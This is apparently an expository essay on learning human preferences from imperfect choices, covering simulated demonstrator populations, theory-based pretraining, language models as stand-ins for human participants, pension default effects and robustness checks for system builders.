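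The method probably also misses flaws that depend on real desires. For example, a picture of a doughnut does little to tempt someone who is earning points for reaching a café on a screen.

### Pretraining on a theory of choice

Bourgin and colleagues collected their dataset partly to test a way of training models with less human data. They started from BEAST, a psychological model of choice between gambles that adds four tendencies to an estimate of each gamble's average payoff: expecting the worst outcome, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending to whether outcomes are gains or losses, and avoiding immediate regret. They used BEAST to predict choices for about 100,000 invented problems, trained a neural network to imitate those predictions, and then trained it further on real choices in small steps.

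They tested it on a 2015 competition to predict what share of people would take each gamble, which offered only 60 problems for training and 30 for testing. Standard machine-learning methods given only the gambles had errors of 5.5 to 7.4 (mean squared error times 100). BEAST alone scored 0.99, the best earlier combination of theory and machine learning 0.70, and the pretrained network 0.53, a 24 per cent improvement. On the 2018 competition, it reduced the winner's error from 0.57 to 0.48, or 16 per cent. (The paper's text gives 16 per cent as the gain over the theory alone, but by its own figures that gain was 31 per cent.)

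Pretraining mattered much less once there was plenty of human data, as the larger dataset shows.

| Share of the human training data used | Reduction in error from pretraining |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 |
| 25% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.002 |

Enough human data can therefore correct a poor theory when the goal is to predict choices. This helps a preference learner less, because the human data don't record which choices were mistakes. Tuning can correct how often simulated people take a gamble, but any labels for mistakes still come from the designer. The network also predicts only the proportion of people who choose each gamble, so a prediction of 60 per cent could mean that six people in ten always take it or that everyone takes it six times in ten.

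### Language models as stand-ins for people

GPT-4o was a poor choice in 2024 for simulating the whole population, even though it had learned from a great deal of human writing. When it reasoned step by step about which of Bourgin and colleagues' gambles a person would take, it nearly always predicted the one with the higher average payoff. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48. A learner trained on such demonstrators would see too few mistakes and would tend to interpret real people's mistakes as preferences.

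GPT-4o was much better at matching how people interpret the choices of others. It ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person choosing liked one particular sweet, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking. But people also tend to treat others as more rational than they really are. A simulated population could therefore agree with human observers, which was the standard in the restaurant experiments, and still contain too few flaws.

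Later results vary with the task. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. A population built from them might have realistic preferences but too few false beliefs. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes language models that, like people, give too much weight to small probabilities they read about and too little to those they learn from experience. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), however, every model's average error was in the opposite direction from the human bias, except on anchoring. Reasoning models were no less biased than the others, so a designer can't simply adjust how rational a demonstrator is by changing how much it reasons.

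Some apparent successes may occur because the experiment was in the models' training data. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and had it answer new questions as that person. These "digital twins" showed a strong default effect (a preference for the preselected option) in a classic experiment, but not in a newly designed one. Pilli and Nallur found that models based on GPT-4 and GPT-5 reproduced the status quo bias of 1,100 people, but this result is harder to interpret because they adapted their scenarios from a well-known study.

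Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between twins and their human counterparts was only 0.20. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the outcomes, which is a particular problem for a population mix because a flaw that affects one person in twenty could disappear. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews other studies in which language models recovered the direction of some experimental effects but could distort their size, which a designer also needs to set flaw strengths.

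Training a model on human choices helps it match real people. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. It typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the response a person actually made, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models.

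A simulated demonstrator has to act on its own, which is harder than predicting a person's next move. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. One pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and after 50 rounds the odds swap. A rule that predicts people will repeat their last choice is right in most rounds, but it may never switch machines when it plays by itself. In some runs, Centaur didn't switch either. In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left, but Centaur did not. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like scores and exploration on that task, so whether Centaur seems human-like depends partly on which features of behaviour researchers compare.

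Centaur-style models are also more reliable close to their training data. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller versions. Some matched Centaur on familiar experiments, but on eighteen new experiments, only three of the fourteen beat the best model that had no training on human choices. The models relied on more than patterns in past choices, since hiding what participants saw and what feedback they received removed about three quarters of what the models had learned. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices also held for people, but the task was close to Centaur's training data, gave no feedback and had independent rounds. The paper recommends using human participants for tasks further from that data.

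Even a perfect imitation of people's behaviour would lack a record of what they want, which a preference learner needs. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) criticises Centaur as a model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur could reproduce every time a smoker lights a cigarette, but nothing in it records whether the smoker wants to quit.

### Equal fit, opposite verdicts

Suppose a designer has two candidate populations for the doughnut shop by the front door, again with invented numbers.

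| Kind of person | Days they stop for doughnuts | Share in population 1 | Share in population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, prefers the café | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Tempted, prefers the café | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Prefers doughnuts | 90% | 10% | 50% |

In both populations, 60 per cent of people stop on nine days out of ten and the rest on one day out of ten, so both fit any record of visits to this shop equally well. But in population 1 a regular visitor has an 83 per cent chance of preferring the café, compared with 17 per cent in population 2. Tuning on these visits gives no reason to move from one population to the other, so the designer will keep whichever one they started with.

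Goldin and Reck found a real case of this in pension saving. Many employees stay at whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default. They behave as if opting out had a cost γ, and choose the rate x that maximises

u(x) − γ if x is not the default, or u(x) if it is

where u(x) is how much they value that rate. Their actual welfare subtracts only π · γ for opting out, where π is the share of the apparent cost that is real. If they are rationally avoiding the effort of choosing, π is 1. If they never thought about the decision, π is 0. If they overestimate the effort, π is somewhere in between. Choices can reveal u and γ but not π.

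Suppose an employee would gain 1,500 dollars from a better rate but acts as if opting out cost 2,000 dollars. They stay with the default whatever π is, but staying is a mistake if π is below 0.75, because the real cost of opting out is then less than 1,500 dollars.

For the firm that Goldin and Reck studied, the best policy changed when π was about 8 per cent, or $160 for the median employee. Below that, the firm should have employees make an active choice, and above it, the firm should set the default that the fewest employees would opt out of. Goldin and Reck doubt that any convincing test could measure π. Earlier work by Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov found that the best default rate was fairly stable across explanations of the behaviour. Goldin and Reck agree that this is often true when forcing a choice is not an option, so some decisions can be made without settling what was a mistake.

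### Impatience, habit and second thoughts

Chan and colleagues counted discounting more steeply than the "true" rate as a flaw, but there is no record of a real person's true rate. The earlier agent with a discount of 0.7 took a reward of 3 one step away over a reward of 10 five steps away. It never reverses its preference, so its choices contain no inconsistency that would suggest a mistake, and it may just care less about the future.

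A perfectly patient person would make the same choice if they thought any promised reward had a 30 per cent chance of falling through at each step. The 10 would then be worth 10 × 0.7⁵, or 1.7, and the 3 would be worth 2.1. The choice is correct if promises really are that unreliable, but rests on a false belief if they are reliable. A guarantee might distinguish this person from the impatient one, provided this person believed it.

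Whether a habit counts as a mistake depends on the period over which it is judged and on whether the effort of thinking is included. Suppose a commuter's usual route is worse than another by 1 unit per trip, and comparing the two would take effort worth 3 units. On any single morning, the commuter is right not to compare them. Over 20 trips, one comparison would gain 20 − 3 = 17 units, so never making it looks like a mistake. Resource rationality explains why people have habits, but a designer still has to choose the period and decide whether to count the effort. If the simulation's reward function leaves that effort out, the simulation will label every such habit as a mistake.

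People also defend some choices on reflection. A smoker might understand the risks, have thought about quitting, and say that the pleasure is worth it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* aims to recover the preferences people would express without the influence of bias, and this smoker seems to have expressed such a preference. Treating the smoking as a mistake would need strong evidence that the reflection itself went wrong. The smoker may be rationalising an addiction, but if a learner can always use that explanation, it will never count what people say as evidence of what they prefer.

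### Deferring to the choice

The difficulty of these cases is an argument for taking people's choices at face value. People know things about their lives that an observer doesn't, and if a designer's theory of error is wrong, it could affect every user in the same direction. Designers can also be accused of paternalism, because their opinion of what people should want, once built into the shares, can look like a finding about what people do want.

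But deferring to people's choices amounts to setting the share of every systematic flaw in the simulated population to zero. A smoker who really does want to quit is then left with a helper that buys cigarettes.

One reply to the charge of paternalism is that psychologists sometimes have good evidence of error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes a famous problem in which people read about Linda, a former student activist. Most judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which cannot be true. The same paper gives the example of a doctor who fixes on an early diagnosis of asthma and overlooks signs of heart failure. Calling this a mistake is hardly paternalistic, since the doctor's own goal is to find the right diagnosis. But this kind of evidence is strongest when nobody disputes the goal, and it is much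 weaker support for claims that someone should save more or eat fewer doughnuts.

A helper could also ask visitors which they prefer. Suppose steering a regular visitor away from the doughnut shop has a benefit of 1 if they prefer the café and -1 if they prefer doughnuts, and answering a question reduces their benefit by 0.1. The table gives the average benefit in the two populations above.

| What the helper does | Population 1 | Population 2 |
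|---|---|---|
| Steers them to the café | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Leaves them alone | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and always gets a true answer | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Asks, and one answer in ten is wrong | 0.63 | −0.03 |

If the answers are true, asking is best in both populations, so the helper doesn't need to know which one matches real people. If one answer in ten is wrong, asking is no longer best in either population, but it comes close in both, whereas steering could do serious harm. Asking also burdens people. Goldin and Reck show that if the effort of choosing is real enough, forcing everyone to make an active choice is the worst possible policy.

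This is also a reason to keep several interpretations open. A helper that considers both populations can look for an action that is acceptable under each, and it needs to work out what people really want only when no such action exists.

### Checks for a builder

A builder can test how a learner copes with an unlisted flaw by leaving a listed one out of training. For example, the builder could train the learner on every flaw type except temptation, then show it tempted demonstrators and see whether it finds their true rewards. It should at least do better than a learner that ignores the demonstrators' behaviour.

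In a grid with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan found that ignoring the demonstrator's learning did much more harm than getting its details wrong. A learner that didn't allow for demonstrators still learning their way around gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4 per cent it started with, even after 181 walks. When the demonstrator had λ = 0.5 in the TD(λ) rule, a learner that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent.

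The next check is to vary the shares over the range that the evidence allows, such as the 2 to 8 per cent from the survey of 200 people. With a hand-written Bayesian model, this means changing a few numbers. A builder who uses a neural network could draw new shares for each batch of simulated demonstrators during training and give them to the network as an extra input. The builder could then change the shares without retraining the network. Rare flaws deserve the most attention, because small changes in their shares can have the largest effects.

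Surveys can't narrow every range, so the builder should also construct pairs of populations like the two above, which behave identically but want different things. If the learner's conclusion about a person depends on which population it was trained on, more data of the same kind won't show which conclusion is right.

Whoever will rely on the learner should receive each conclusion together with the point at which it changes, as in Goldin and Reck's work on pensions. For the walk past the doughnut shop, they would read that the person probably prefers the café if more than about 5 per cent of people are tempted, and probably prefers doughnuts otherwise. They should also see that the share estimated from the survey is between 2 and 8 per cent, so a helper should ask before acting on either conclusion.
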